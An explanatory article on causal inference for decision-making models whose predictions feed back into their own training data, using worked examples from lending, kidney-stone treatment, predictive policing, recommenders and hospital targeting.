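# Causal reasoning for models whose decisions shape their own future data

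## Predicting an outcome and causing one

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates what an action changes, rather than what tends to accompany it. Epidemiologists and economists have long used it to judge treatments and public programmes, and machine learning engineers need it when a model does more than forecast. A *decision-making model* is a model whose outputs choose, or strongly influence, an action on people or the world, such as granting a loan, prescribing a drug, sending out a police patrol or recommending a video. Engineers then train the next model on data about the results of those actions. This path from a model's decisions back to its own training data is a *feedback loop*. In such a loop, an early mistake can persist or grow and harm the people subject to the decisions.

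Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank whose model estimates that a loan applicant has an elevated risk of default, so the bank charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay and raises the risk further. If the applicant defaults, the bank's data will include another risky-looking customer who failed to pay, but that record won't separate the effect of the customer's circumstances from the effect of the interest rate.

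An analyst could want either of two numbers from such files. P(default | high rate) is the share of customers charged a high rate who defaulted. P(default | do(high rate)) is the share of all customers who would default if the bank charged everyone the high rate. The do() marks an *intervention*, meaning that somebody sets the rate instead of just observing it.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan customers, half of them with insecure jobs. Of the insecure customers, 30% default if charged a high interest rate and 20% if charged a low one. Of the secure customers, 10% default at the high interest rate and 5% at the low one. The bank charges the high rate to 400 of the 500 insecure customers and 100 of the 500 secure ones. Its files then show defaults on 26% of high-rate loans and 8% of low-rate loans, a gap of 18 percentage points. Yet moving all 1,000 customers from the low rate to the high one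 would raise defaults by only 7.5 points, from 12.5% to 20%. An auditor estimating how many existing high-rate loans will fail should use the 26%, but a bank choosing its rates should use the estimated effect of changing them.

A variable can predict an outcome very well without having any effect on it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The gauge's reading is an excellent guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing it to zero doesn't change that pressure.

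### A working vocabulary

The bank's way of setting rates is a *policy*, a rule that maps what the decision-maker knows about a case to an action, or to a probability for each action. "Charge 12% if the predicted risk exceeds one in ten, otherwise 6%" is a policy. A doctor's habit of sending the most severe cases to surgery is also a policy.

A *potential outcome* is the outcome a case would have under a given action, whether or not anyone took that action. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate this with two heart patients. Zeus receives a transplant and is dead five days later, though he would have lived without it. Hera receives one and lives, as she would have done anyway. The transplant caused Zeus's death but did not affect Hera's survival. In practice, nobody could know this, because researchers can observe only one of each patient's two potential outcomes. They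 usually estimate the average effect in a population instead, by comparing the death rate if everybody had the transplant with the death rate if nobody did.

Such averages would be easy to calculate from the records if the people who received an action resembled those who did not. Often they differ because of a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome. Insecure work is a confounder in the bank's case because it raises the interest rate and, separately, the chance of default. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) describes confounding as the difference between P(outcome | action) and P(outcome | do(action)). For the high rate in the invented figures, these probabilities are 26% and 20%.

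A *causal graph* is a diagram in which each arrow means that one variable directly influences another. The bank's graph has arrows from job security to the rate, from job security to default, and from the rate to default. Intervening on the rate deletes the arrow from job security to the rate, because the customer's job no longer affects what the bank charges. The other two arrows stay. Drawing the graph takes knowledge from outside the data. Kaddour and colleagues show that a graph in which rain makes the pavement slippery can imply exactly the same statistical independencies as a reversed one in which slipperiness causes rain. Rejecting the reversed graph requires some knowledge of weather.

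*Identification* means showing that a causal quantity can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions. The effect of the rate is identifiable if job security is the only confounder and the bank recorded it. If the bank didn't record it, the files are compatible with several effects, and more files of the same kind would not narrow them down. *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning* (Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues) describes the same problem in public policy. Even when large administrative datasets exist, analysts can rarely recover from them the rules caseworkers used to decide whom to help.

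Identification also usually requires *overlap*, which means that every action of interest had a non-zero chance of being taken in every kind of case. The bank can learn how a low rate affects customers with insecure jobs if some of them received a low rate.

### The kidney-stone table

Confounding can exaggerate an effect or even reverse the ranking of two actions. The classic demonstration of a reversal is a medical comparison from 1986, which Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) use in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* to explain a problem in the Bing search engine's advertising system. In the comparison, 350 patients received treatment A, open surgery, and another 350 received treatment B, a less invasive procedure called percutaneous nephrolithotomy.

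| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81/87 (93%) | 192/263 (73%) | 273/350 (78%) |
| Treatment B | 234/270 (87%) | 55/80 (69%) | 289/350 (83%) |

B has the better success rate overall, but A has the better rate for both small and large stones. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It arises here because the doctors knew the size of each stone and gave the gentler treatment, B, mostly to the easier cases. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), 24% of patients with small stones received A, compared with 77% of those with large stones. Large stones are harder to treat by either method, and three quarters of A's patients had them, while fewer than a quarter of B's did.

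To compare the treatments fairly, one has to give each the same mixture of patients. The observed success rate of a treatment a is an average over stone sizes z, with weights that reflect who received it:

P(y | a) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z | a)

Now suppose a hospital gave everybody treatment a. The arrow from stone size to treatment disappears, so the patients on a would have the same mixture of stones as the whole population. The success rate within each size stays as it was. Only the weights change, from P(z | a) to P(z), and the result is the *adjustment formula*:

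P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z)

Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones, so the weights are 0.51 and 0.49.

P(success | do(A)) = (81/87 × 0.51) + (192/263 × 0.49) ≈ 0.833

P(success | do(B)) = (234/270 × 0.51) + (55/80 × 0.49) ≈ 0.779

If all 700 patients received A, we would expect about 583 successes, compared with about 545 if they all received B, even though B had the higher overall success rate. Bottou and colleagues say that a hospital that moved everyone to B because of the overall rates would have been disappointed.

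The result depends on the causal graph being right. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) sets several possible causal diagrams beside this table and picks the one in which stone size affects both treatment and recovery, because doctors did take size into account. If z had been something the treatment altered, such as inflammation a week after the operation, the same averaging could have removed part of the effect. An unrecorded confounder might also change the answer. Bottou and colleagues regard randomisation as arguably the only correct solution to this problem, because a coin toss is independent of every confounder, including the unknown ones.

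Bing's logs contained a similar reversal. The engineers wanted to know whether a highly clickable advertisement at the top of a page helps or hurts the one below it. In two samples of 2,000 pages, users clicked the second advertisement on 7.5% of pages where the model gave the top one a high click probability, and on 6.2% where it gave a low one. When the team split the pages by the second advertisement's own predicted click probability, users clicked it less often below a highly clickable advertisement in both groups, at 4.8% against 5.1% where that prediction was low and 15.6% against 18.1% where it was high. The likely confounder is the user's intention, since people who are shopping click more on everything. Bottou and colleagues do not treat the split figures as settled either, because the log does not record intention and the model's prediction is only a proxy for it.

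### How a feedback loop breaks the usual assumptions

Causal estimates from records commonly rely on three assumptions: no unmeasured confounding, overlap, and no effect of one person's decision on another person's outcome. Hernán and Robins call the conditions for such estimates "often heroic" even in ordinary observational studies. Feedback loops make all three assumptions especially hard to meet.

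*No unmeasured confounding* requires that the analyst has recorded every factor needed to make the people who received different actions comparable. No dataset can confirm this, because the check would compare potential outcomes under an action between people who received it and people who did not, and the second group's outcomes under that action are unknown. A feedback loop adds a confounder that the system itself creates. For example, a customer who paid a high interest rate last year may have little cash this year as a result. The shortage worsens the score that determines this year's rate, and it also makes default more likely whatever the rate. If the training table leaves out both last year's rate and the cash balance, the bank's earlier decision confounds its estimate of how this year's rate affects default.

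Overlap fails because most deployed models are deterministic, so the same features always produce the same prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) considers what this means for a lender. Applicants with the same features all receive the same prediction, and therefore the same interest rate. A formula that attributes all of the default risk to the applicant's features can then fit the data just as well as one that attributes part of it to the rate. The paper proves that without further structure the effect of the prediction is not identifiable from such data. Collecting more data from the same model does not help, but randomising some decisions does. If the operator also records the probability of each action, analysts can later reweight the results to evaluate other policies.

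The third assumption, which statisticians call *no interference*, fails because customers share a model. When one baker repays a loan, retraining may lower the predicted risk for bakers in general, so that the next baker gets a cheaper loan. The effect of a loan on a given baker then has no single value, because it depends on whom else the bank lent to.

Even a randomised experiment can fail to isolate the effect of a change when data from both groups trains the same models. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) describes a hypothetical video platform that tests a new ranking rule on a random share of its users. Both the old and the new rule combine predictions of whether a user will finish a video and how long they will spend on it. The new rule gives more weight to time, so its users see more long videos. The platform then retrains its prediction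 models on pooled data from both groups. This changes the predictions for everybody, including users still on the old rule, so the control group no longer shows what the platform would be like without the change. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) calls this design pervasive throughout the industry and adds that one policy can also affect another's results through features computed from the data it collected.

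### Why a deployed model moves its own data

Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples to predict an outcome, does not account for the effect of a model's predictions on future data. The developer searches for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss, a measure of prediction error, on pairs of features and outcomes from one fixed distribution D. Held-out data are a fair test only if future cases also come from D. The standard formulation assumes a data-generating process "impervious to any model's predictions" (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

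For many tasks, it is safe to assume that a prediction and the decision based on it do not change the outcome being predicted. Labelling a photograph, for example, does not change what it shows. Kern and colleagues give the less obvious example of hospital discharge. Keeping a patient in or sending them home typically does not change the course of the underlying disease, so a good prediction of that course may be enough for a good decision.

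The bank's model is different, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues locate the difference in one extra arrow, from the prediction to the outcome. With X for the applicant's features, Ŷ for the prediction and Y for the outcome, the relation that supervised learning tries to capture becomes

P(Y | X) = Σ_ŷ P(Y | Ŷ = ŷ, X) P(Ŷ = ŷ | X)

The last factor is the deployed model. Suppose again that 30% of customers with insecure jobs default when charged the high interest rate and 20% default when charged the low one, and that the old model put all of them on the high rate. The records show a default risk of 30% for this group, and a new model trained on them could reproduce that figure perfectly on held-out data. If the bank then used the new model to offer the group low rates, the risk would fall to 20% and the model would overestimate it from the first day, even though only the customers' interest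 rate had changed.

Each model thus produces its own distribution. Perdomo and colleagues call prediction of this kind performative prediction. They write the distribution as D(θ) and relate it to the do() notation, since it results from an intervention that sets the model's parameters to θ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the bank could repair part of the problem by predicting default separately for each interest rate, with the rate as an input to the model. To learn this from its files, the bank would generally need records of similar customers at different rates, which is the overlap condition again. A harder problem would remain, because customers who know that a model is scoring them may change their payment habits to suit it, and the correlations in the old records would then no longer hold.

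## Finding where a model's decisions enter its own data

To correct for its own influence on its records, a bank has to know where that influence enters them. Its engineers can check whether each entry in the training table would be different if the bank had decided differently last year. Refusing a loan leaves the repayment column blank. Charging a high rate makes a default in that column more likely. And if a refused baker discourages other bakers from applying, the table will lack the rows their applications would have added.

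### Five loops

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort such paths by the part of the system that a decision affects. They describe the system as a chain. A person comes to the decision-maker with real attributes, such as the ability to repay, that the decision-maker cannot see. The decision-maker relies instead on recorded features, such as a credit score, and later on a recorded outcome, such as repayment. A model trained on past features and outcomes makes a prediction, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision. The decision can then affect who comes forward, their attributes, the features, the outcomes, or the data that train the model. These five loops cover every case that Pagan and colleagues found in 24 papers on the subject.

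A *sampling loop* changes who comes forward. For example, voice assistants have understood native speakers better than people with foreign accents. If people with accents stop using the product, the new recordings come mostly from native speakers, and the next model may understand accented speech even less well. A *model loop* changes which cases become training examples. For example, an employer learns how well people do the job only for the candidates it hired. Outcomes that exist only for cases given a certain decision are called selective labels. There is no model loop if a case enters the training data whatever the decision. Both loops tend to produce representation bias, a mismatch between the training data and the population the model serves.

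In an *individual loop*, the model's decisions change the person. A news recommender that keeps showing a reader one side of a political question may shift the reader's opinion. Pagan and colleagues link this loop to historical bias, in which the data accurately describe a world that contains inequalities produced by earlier unfair decisions. Better measurement would therefore not remove the bias.

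The other two loops affect the measurements themselves. In a *feature loop*, the decision changes what the system records about a person. A borrower who repays a loan gets a better credit score, while an equally reliable applicant whom the bank rejected can't improve their score this way. In an *outcome loop*, the decision changes the result the model is trying to predict, as when a high interest rate causes a default. Either loop can produce measurement bias, in which the recorded number reflects the underlying attribute less accurately, often for some groups more than others.

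It can be hard to tell an individual loop from a feature loop. When a college publishes its admission rule, applicants may study harder and arrive better prepared, or they may practise for the entrance test and raise only their scores. The college's records could look the same in both cases. Pagan and colleagues call loops of this kind adversarial, because people change their behaviour to get a better decision. A single lending policy could also set off all five loops at once. The classification is therefore most useful as a checklist of possible loops. Whether a given loop exists is a causal question that has to be investigated at the particular bank or college.

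Feedback loops can reduce a model's bias as well as increase it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, where a model decided whether to recommend a certain item, and they switched on one loop at a time. With a sampling loop, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. With an outcome loop, the recommendation itself changed the chance of a click, and the retrained model ended up overestimating one group's interest and underestimating the other's. With a feature loop, the platform started out underestimating one group's interest, but each recommendation produced a new record of what users liked, and the bias eventually vanished. This worked because the simulated clicks measured users' interests accurately, which they would not have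 done if the recommendations had also changed what people clicked on.

A model's predictions can also help people while making its future data misleading. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital models. A prediction that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes the prediction come true. A prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital can lead to follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The follow-up care is good for patients, but it produces records in which people with worrying symptoms rarely return to hospital. A new model trained on those records could rate such patients as low-risk, and the hospital might then stop the care that had kept them well.

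### An urn model of police patrols

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to choose where officers patrol. Police discover some crimes only by being there, so the software's choices affect the records it later uses. It is the best-studied example of such a loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the process as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in A, and each black ball represents one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. The officer adds another ball of that colour only if the patrol finds a crime, so the area without a patrol cannot gain a ball that day.

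The model assumes that an officer in an area finds crime at that area's true rate, which is generous to the police. If this rate is the same in both areas, the share of red balls settles in the long run at a random level, drawn from the distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with six red and four black, the long-run share averages 60% red, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. A larger starting archive makes the outcome more predictable but no more accurate. With 600 red and 400 black balls, the share will stay close to 60%, although the two areas have equal crime. An officer who chose an area each morning by tossing a fair coin would soon discover that the rates were equal.

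Now suppose that a patrol finds crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. If x is B's share of the balls, the probability that the next new ball belongs to B is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

For any x between 0 and 1, this is larger than x. When the urn is evenly split, for example, 52.4% of new balls belong to B. That matches B's true share of the crime, so data collected under an even split would give the department the right answer. But adding those balls raises x above one half, so more patrols go to B and the next new ball is slightly more likely to be B's. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the urn, and therefore of the patrols, tends to 100% with probability 1, even though the areas' crime rates differ by only one percentage point.

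This result describes an endless run, and with rates so close together the drift is extremely slow. If balls arrived at exactly their expected rates, an urn that began evenly split would have to grow more than ten-billion-fold before B held 90% of it. Bigger differences in crime speed up the drift, and so does discarding old records, because they no longer dilute the new ones. In their simulations, Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing after each round, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. They used figures from Oakland, California, where the area with the most police records had 609 records and an estimated 3.69 drug offences a day, and the area with the second most had 379 records and an estimated 2.82 offences a day. A fair split would send 57% of patrols to the first area, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn moved towards sending all of them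 there.

### Residents' reports and a correction

Police also learn of crimes from residents, who can call from areas no officer has visited. Suppose that these reports reflect the true crime rates and carry the same weight as officers' own discoveries. In the Oakland example, a patrol in the first area then adds an average of 3.69 balls for that area and 1.41 for the second. A patrol in the second area adds an average of 2.82 balls for that area and about 1.85 for the first. The urn settles where each area's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones. At that point, about 60% of patrols go to the first area, close to the correct 57%.

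Reports can remove most but not all of the error in this example. The two areas would get exactly the right shares only if the department ignored its officers' discoveries or if the crime rates were equal, and with equal rates there would be little reason to use the software. Ensign and colleagues add that their assumption about reports probably makes the result look better than it would be in practice, since real reports may depend on where the police are.

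Their correction discounts discoveries from places that officers visit often. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball has the other colour. With p_A and p_B for the two areas' current shares of the urn, the chances of adding a ball become

A: p_A × λ_A × p_B

B: p_B × λ_B × p_A

where λ_A and λ_B are the true crime rates. The factor p_A × p_B is the same in both lines, so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, however lopsided the urn has become.

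Suppose, for example, that officers spend 90 days in A and 10 in B, and find crime on 10% of days in each. They will discover about nine crimes in A and one in B. If they keep 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, each area contributes 0.9 records on average. Another option is to keep every record and give it a weight inversely proportional to the chance of the visit that produced it. Survey statisticians have long used such weights when some households are more likely than others to be sampled. Reports from residents do not need this correction, because they do not depend on a patrol.

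Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction on PredPol, a commercial program based on a model of earthquake aftershocks. PredPol's predicted crime rate for an area is

λ(t) = μ + Σ_i θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ is a constant background rate, and each past crime, recorded at time t_i, adds a boost that fades with time. The program cannot distinguish an area with little crime from one with few patrols, because both produce few records. In 300 simulated years of patrols in pairs of Oakland areas, its predictions fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the true ratio of crime rates. When the researchers filtered the discovered crimes before passing them to the program, the predictions hovered around the true ratio, though with considerable noise. A department could apply this filter without access to the program's code.

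The correction depends on conditions that may not hold in a real city. Officers must sometimes visit every area (the overlap condition), and someone must know how likely each visit was. The paper treats two areas and warns that the much smaller probabilities in a city with hundreds could cause technical problems. It also warns that if discoveries and reports do not track true crime rates, the loop remains and the correction may fail. An officer who makes more arrests for the same conduct in one neighbourhood than in another will bias the records, and adjusting for visits cannot remove that bias.

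### The Oakland simulation and its critics

The urn was an attempt to explain an earlier result. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied PredPol's published algorithm to Oakland's police records of drug crime. To estimate drug use independently of those records, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income districts had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere in the city. Given the police records, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

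The algorithm produced these results without a feedback loop, by repeating a pattern already in the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac simulated running the algorithm on every day of 2011. They added 20% to the crimes observed wherever it sent police and included the extra records in the next day's data. The algorithm's predictions for the targeted places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real department.

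Critics objected that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests, that people don't always take drugs at home, and that PredPol does not predict drug crime at all. Lum answered them in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest. The study used drug crime because health surveys offer a check on police records, and no such check exists for burglary. The feedback result does not depend on where people take drugs, because adding the crimes officers discover in targeted places would distort even records that were representative at first. This last reply seems right, but it leaves open how many crimes officers discover on patrol when the software targets burglary.

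Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) press that point in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* They argue that most such software uses crimes reported by victims, so any loop would pull patrols towards places where people are calling for help. PredPol grew out of Brantingham and Mohler's own research. The paper uses data from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions, where officers received a map of twenty target boxes each day, chosen at random from either the algorithm or a human analyst. Arrests inside the boxes were about twice as high on the algorithm's days, roughly in line with the greater amount of crime there. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's.

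In *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) reanalysed the trial using arrests per resident and reported that the arrest rate of Black people in the target boxes rose in all three divisions, by 122% in one. Adjusting for population cannot change these percentages, because the same people lived in the division on both kinds of day. Arrests of white and Latino people mostly rose as well. The reanalysis does show that Black residents had higher arrest rates to begin with, so a similar percentage rise meant more additional arrests per person.

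Neither analysis tests for feedback. Days using the algorithm's map alternated with days using the analyst's map within the same divisions, and crimes recorded on both kinds of day would have gone into the same files. If the records were drifting towards certain blocks, the drift would have affected both maps. Shared training data can spoil experiments on video platforms in the same way.

There is even less evidence from ordinary use. The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions, made between 2018 and 2021 for 38 American cities and counties, which its reporters had obtained from an unsecured server. The most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had larger shares of Black and Latino residents than the jurisdictions around them. In arrest records from eleven departments, arrest rates in the predicted areas were about the same on days with and without a prediction. Nearly every department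 refused to provide data on how officers had responded to individual predictions. These data cannot establish that officers acted on the software's advice or that they recorded more crime as a result, and a feedback loop requires both.

Reports from victims can also bias predictions. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which the software predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom go to the police. This bias arose without any feedback from patrols.

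Semsar and colleagues' own study compares the predictive software PredPol with the older practice of sending officers where the most past crime was recorded, a comparison the earlier simulations had left out. They simulated both for 300 days on Baltimore's crime records, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted. Both methods developed feedback loops. In most settings PredPol was fairer on average between Black and white neighbourhoods, but its bias grew faster, so the ranking might reverse over a longer period. In some settings the loop drew more police to white neighbourhoods. The mechanism in the urn model thus appears in richer models too, but whom it harms depends on the records a city starts with, and nobody has yet measured its strength in a working police department.

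### Recommenders that make users more alike

People on a video or shopping site choose partly from what the site shows them, and the site then treats their choices as evidence of taste. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop in communities of 100 users. In each round, each user chose one new item based on how good it looked and how high it ranked in the list. Users' preferences were fixed, so any convergence in their behaviour had to come from the recommendations.

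The experiment compared four common recommendation methods. One recommended popular items, another recommended items that matched the user's profile, and a third recommended items the user's friends had chosen. The fourth, matrix factorisation, based its recommendations on a statistical summary of everyone's past choices. The researchers also included a random recommender and an ideal one that had access to each user's true preferences. In one version of the experiment, they trained each system once, after 50 rounds, and observed it for another 50. In the other, they trained each system after 10 rounds and retrained it in each of the remaining 90. They averaged the results over ten simulated worlds.

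Chaney and colleagues measured similarity by pairing each user with the one the system considered most alike, then dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. People with similar tastes should like similar things, so they subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender. When the system was trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then drifted back. With repeated retraining, every method except the random one kept making users more alike than their preferences warranted, with no matching gain in *utility*, the value to users of the items they chose.

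Some users were also harmed more than others. Those who got less value than the ideal system would have given them tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'. People with unusual tastes may be especially at risk, because a model that summarises everyone in a few dimensions describes their tastes badly.

Two features of the simulation limit how well its results generalize. Users already knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it, so recommendations could steer their choices but teach them little. Real recommenders may do more good by introducing people to things they had never heard of. Every simulated user also made exactly one choice per round, so nobody could get bored and leave, and the sampling loop could not appear.

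The same loop distorts comparisons between recommenders. If engineers test new systems on choices people made under an old one, the test favours the candidate that most resembles the old system. Chaney and colleagues advise companies to at least record what the system recommended alongside what users chose. Without that record, nobody can separate the recommender's influence from users' own preferences or apply a causal correction.

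### Looking for a loop by adding noise

Engineers can trace paths by hand when they know what a model's output affects, but in a large company, dozens of models may take each other's outputs as inputs. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues give the example of a search engine that predicts which results are news. It features those results more prominently, so people click on them more, and the extra clicks make the results look even more like news. Comparing today's predictions with tomorrow's would not reveal this feedback, because the two are strongly correlated even without it, as when a page about an election is news on both days.

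Their method adds a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it. The number is unrelated to anything else, so if tomorrow's prediction for the same page tends to be higher when today's random number was higher, today's prediction must have affected tomorrow's inputs. The engineers can detect this effect without guessing how the prediction reached those inputs.

In the simplest case, feedback is proportional to the published prediction. Write ŷ_t for today's prediction, ν for the noise and γ for the strength of the feedback. Publishing ŷ_t + ν instead of ŷ_t then changes tomorrow's prediction by γν, and the engineers can estimate γ by regressing tomorrow's predictions on the noise:

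γ̂ = Cov(ŷ_{t+1}, ν) / Var(ν)

The standard error of this estimate is about σ / (σ_ν √n), where σ is the natural spread of tomorrow's predictions, σ_ν is the spread of the noise and n is the number of cases. With σ = 1, σ_ν = 0.1 and 50,000 cases, it is about 0.045. Engineers can reduce it without adding more noise by first subtracting the part of tomorrow's prediction that today's explains, which is usually large. If that removes 90% of the variance, the standard error falls to about 0.014. Wager and colleagues extend the method to feedback that follows a curve or jumps at a threshold, as it might if the search engine featured only results above a certain score.

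The researchers tried the method on a classifier that a search engine was already using and that engineers were about to connect more closely to other models. They used about 100,000 logged cases instead of adding noise to live searches. They fitted the classifier on half the cases and planted artificial feedback in the other half with about half a dozen rules, such as raising a feature by a random amount if it was already high and the published prediction was positive. They then simulated five periods with added noise. The estimated feedback curve roughly matched the true curve's shape, even though the planted rules broke the method's assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. The pilot is good evidence that the statistics work at a realistic scale, but it could not show whether the search engine had a feedback loop of its own.

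The method works best for loops that run through an individual case's features, because it holds the model fixed and compares each case's noise with that case's next prediction. When retraining spreads the effect of one case across everyone's predictions, this comparison will miss most of it. The method also needs a next prediction, so it can't be used for a person who has stopped using a voice assistant.

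## Choosing the causal question a model must answer

After finding where a feedback loop enters the records, modelers must still decide what the next model should predict. Suppose a hospital wants to find high-risk patients and send nurses to visit them at home after discharge. The hospital has to specify which risk it means, over what period, and whether it wants to know how ill patients will be or how much a nurse could help them.

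A more precise question is, "Among patients leaving this hospital, how much would a home visit in the first week change the chance of returning to hospital within 30 days, compared with no visit?" This specifies the people, the action, the alternative, the outcome and the period.

The action matters because one prediction can inform several decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes American courts that use the same risk scores both for jailing defendants before trial and for supervised release, which can mean an electronic tag or help from a counsellor. Jail, a tag and a counsellor will have different effects on whether someone turns up in court. The outcome needs similar care. Many health systems want to know how ill a patient will be but predict future medical costs instead, because billing records contain costs.

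### Four targets

Let Y be 1 if a patient returns to hospital within 30 days and 0 otherwise, and let X be the patient's recorded features. Y(1) and Y(0) are the potential outcomes with and without a home visit. The hospital could ask for any of four quantities.

*Risk under past practice*, E[Y | X], is the share of similar patients who came back under the care the hospital was providing at the time. An ordinary model trained on the hospital's records estimates this.

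*Risk if nothing is done*, E[Y(0) | X], is the share who would come back if nobody received a visit.

*The effect of acting*, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], is the average change a visit would make for patients with the same features. It is usually the closest an analyst can get to the effect on one person.

*The value of a policy*, E[Y(π)], is the average outcome if the hospital used the rule π to decide who gets a visit.

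The invented figures below describe four groups of 100 patients. We assume that, within each group, the patients nurses visited in the past were similar to those they did not visit.

| Group | Past visits | Returns in past records | Returns if nobody gets a visit | Returns if everyone gets a visit | Returns prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 50 | 58 | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Complex medication | 90 | 23 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
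| Living alone | 40 | 34 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Minor surgery | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The hospital can make 200 visits. If it ranks patients by risk under past practice, it will visit those with heart failure and those living alone. If it ranks them by risk without a visit, it will visit those with heart failure and those on complex medication. If it ranks them by how much they would benefit from a visit, it will visit those on complex medication and those living alone.

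To compare these policies, one can use a formula that Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, apply to randomised trials:

E[Y(π)] = E[Y(0)] + P(π = 1) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | π = 1]

Without visits, 160 of the 400 patients would return, a rate of 0.40. Ranking by benefit gives half of the 400 patients a visit that lowers their risk by 22.5 percentage points on average, so the rate falls to 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.225 = 0.2875, or 115 patients. Ranking by untreated risk leads to 126 returns, and ranking by risk under past practice to 141. The last result is worse than the 136 or so returns expected from choosing patients at random, and worse than the 125 the nurses achieved with the same number of visits before the hospital had a model. Patients on complex medication had looked safe only because nurses were visiting nearly all of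 them.

Retraining would not solve the problem. After a year of visits to the heart failure and living-alone groups, the new records would show 50 returns among patients on complex medication and 25 among those living alone. The retrained model would move the visits from patients living alone to those on complex medication, and a year later it would move them back. It would never find the best policy, because heart failure patients would always have the highest recorded risk.

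Liu and colleagues find that models of risk under past practice are nevertheless the usual choice. Such models can also become inaccurate when a programme grows or ends for reasons unrelated to the model. For instance, courts that have introduced services to help defendants may still use scores developed before those services existed, which can overestimate the risk of rearrest.

The policy's value can also depend on things that a list of individual effects leaves out. If the same nurses have to make twice as many visits, each visit may be shorter and do less good.

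### The asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, a medical project nearly used risk under past practice to decide whom to admit to hospital. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

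Another program in the project produced readable rules, and according to one of them, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that they decided the rule probably reflected a true pattern. The doctors reasoned that people with asthma watch their breathing and probably sought help sooner. Hospitals usually admitted them, often directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. The project did not test this explanation with an experiment.

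The prediction was right as an estimate of risk under past practice. Held-out patients would have confirmed it, since they had received the same kind of care. Caruana points out that an insurer could properly use it to forecast costs, although the forecast would fail if hospitals changed whom they admitted. The doctors, however, needed to know the risk of death if the patient stayed at home. The recorded death rate for asthma patients already included the benefit of intensive care, so a hospital that sent them home because of that low rate would have taken away the treatment that produced it.

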